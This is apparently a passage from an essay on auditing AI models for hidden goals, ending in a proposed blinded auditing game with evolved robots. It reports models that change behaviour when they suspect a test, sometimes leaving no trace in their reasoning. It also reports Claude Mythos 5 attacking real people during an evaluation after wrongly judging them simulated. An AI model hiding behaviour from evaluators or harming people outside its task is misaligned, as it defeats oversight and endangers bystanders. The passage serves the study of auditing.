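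If a model hid some behaviour whenever it suspected it was being tested, only 4 per cent of such tests could reveal it. An auditor would need about 74 independent tests for a 95 per cent chance of including at least one in which the model had no suspicion. But a model can suspect a test and still behave as it otherwise would. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses figures that Anthropic obtained by examining the model's internal activity. Awareness of a test appeared to influence a concrete choice in 43 per cent of audit transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. As cheema objects, Anthropic gives little indication of whether this influence made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

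Reading a model's written reasoning is only a partial remedy. *where we are on evaluation awareness* mentions a case in which a model acted on its awareness of being evaluated but left no trace of it in that reasoning. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators therefore need access to models' internals. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many other properties that help people oversee models were also weakening, some faster than they had expected.

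A model's belief that it is in a test can also be wrong. During a security evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators count such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated.

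Developers now base large claims on audits of this kind. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed in its models, and it lists undetected evaluation awareness as a limitation of that argument. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the argument in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review relied entirely on what Anthropic had written, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, though it removed nothing.

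### What carries over to evolved agents

The lamp robot has no concept of a test, so an auditor can ignore evaluation awareness unless an audit was part of the selection process. But the auditor loses the best sources of evidence from the 2025 game. A robot can't continue a sentence or write the user's questions, and its training records list scores, arenas and ancestors but include no document that describes its objective.

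Planted goals also form differently from evolved ones. The red teams added a narrow behaviour to a model that already had its other abilities, and Sheshadri and colleagues warn that behaviour added this way may be easier to find than behaviour that emerges more diffusely. In an evolved controller, the objective and the skills that serve it develop together, often in the same connections. An auditor could compare the robot with its ancestors, but would rarely find one that had all of the robot's skills but not its objective.

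A computer can list every transition of a small Markov Brain, but nobody can check every internal state of a model with 70 billion parameters. An auditor can therefore examine every part of a small controller, though they may still misinterpret what it does.

Language models tuned by evolution strategies, as in the work of Qiu and colleagues, would make a useful intermediate case. A red team could tune one copy of a language model by evolution strategies and another by gradient descent, using the same reward model, one that really does overrate chocolate. No document would mention the error, so auditors with the training records would have to infer it by comparing the scores of recipes with and without chocolate. The tools in *AuditBench* need only a model's text or its internal activity, so they would work on both copies. If auditors did consistently worse with one tuning method across many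 such pairs, the method would be the likely reason.

Such models might be easier to audit than those in *AuditBench* because nobody would have trained them not to confess. But they might also be unable to confess. The models in the planted games had read descriptions of their behaviour or learned from clear demonstrations of it, while a model that had only received scores might exploit an error without being able to describe it.

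### A blinded test for evolved robots

An auditing game with evolved robots would need few resources, and auditors could play it repeatedly because each new robot has a new answer to find. Suppose a lamp and a buzzer both stand beside the food in every scored trial. The robots have the same sensors as the lamp robot, plus a microphone on each side. The organisers run several hundred separate searches and keep the best robot from each, because robots from the same search share ancestors and often circuits.

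The organisers don't have to plant goals, because selection can't favour either cue while the lamp and the buzzer always coincide, and different runs may therefore produce robots that follow different cues. To find out which cue each robot follows, the organisers put the lamp and the buzzer in opposite corners and run the robot a hundred times, swapping the corners at random. A robot counts as a lamp-follower if it goes to the lamp in at least 90 trials, and as a buzzer-follower if it goes to the buzzer in at least 90. The organisers choose twenty of each, so that an auditor who always answers "lamp" gets half right. If too few robots follow the buzzer, they can run more searches with a dimmer lamp.

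The auditors receive the forty controllers in random order and say which cue each robot follows. They may not run a controller with the two cues apart, since that would repeat the organisers' test. Someone tossing a coin for each robot would get 26 or more right only about 4 per cent of the time, so a single round could show whether a method works better than guessing.

Different teams would get different materials. One team might see only recordings of the robots' movements in the scored trials. That team should do little better than chance, and if it did much better, the organisers would know that something in the recordings revealed the answers. A second team could silence parts of the controllers, and a third could read the wiring and the lineages.

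Silencing the light sensors would identify a robot that relies on the lamp alone. A robot that can use either cue is harder to classify, because it can still use one when the other is silenced. To predict where it goes when the cues conflict, an auditor would have to determine from the wiring which signal overrides the other. Results on these robots would show what circuit tracing adds to lesions.

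A robot that follows the lamp may still be seeking food, so the organisers could also ask whether it would leave the lamp for food nearby. They could begin, as Marks and colleagues did, with an open phase in which the auditors write down what they think each robot seeks before learning that the question concerns a lamp and a buzzer. This would be closer to a real audit, where nobody gives the auditors two candidate goals to choose between.

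A further version could test whether auditors can detect a goal that doesn't show in the behavior they observe. In half of the searches, one trial in twenty would take place in the dark and award points for reaching a corner. The auditors would see only recordings of the lit trials and the scoring rule for food, and would try to identify the robots that had evolved to seek corners. Robots from the other searches would serve as controls, and wrongly flagging one would count against an auditor. Even this version might be too easy, because selection would have built and refined the corner-seeking circuit, while a circuit that had never affected any ancestor's score could be weaker and more entangled with the rest of the network.
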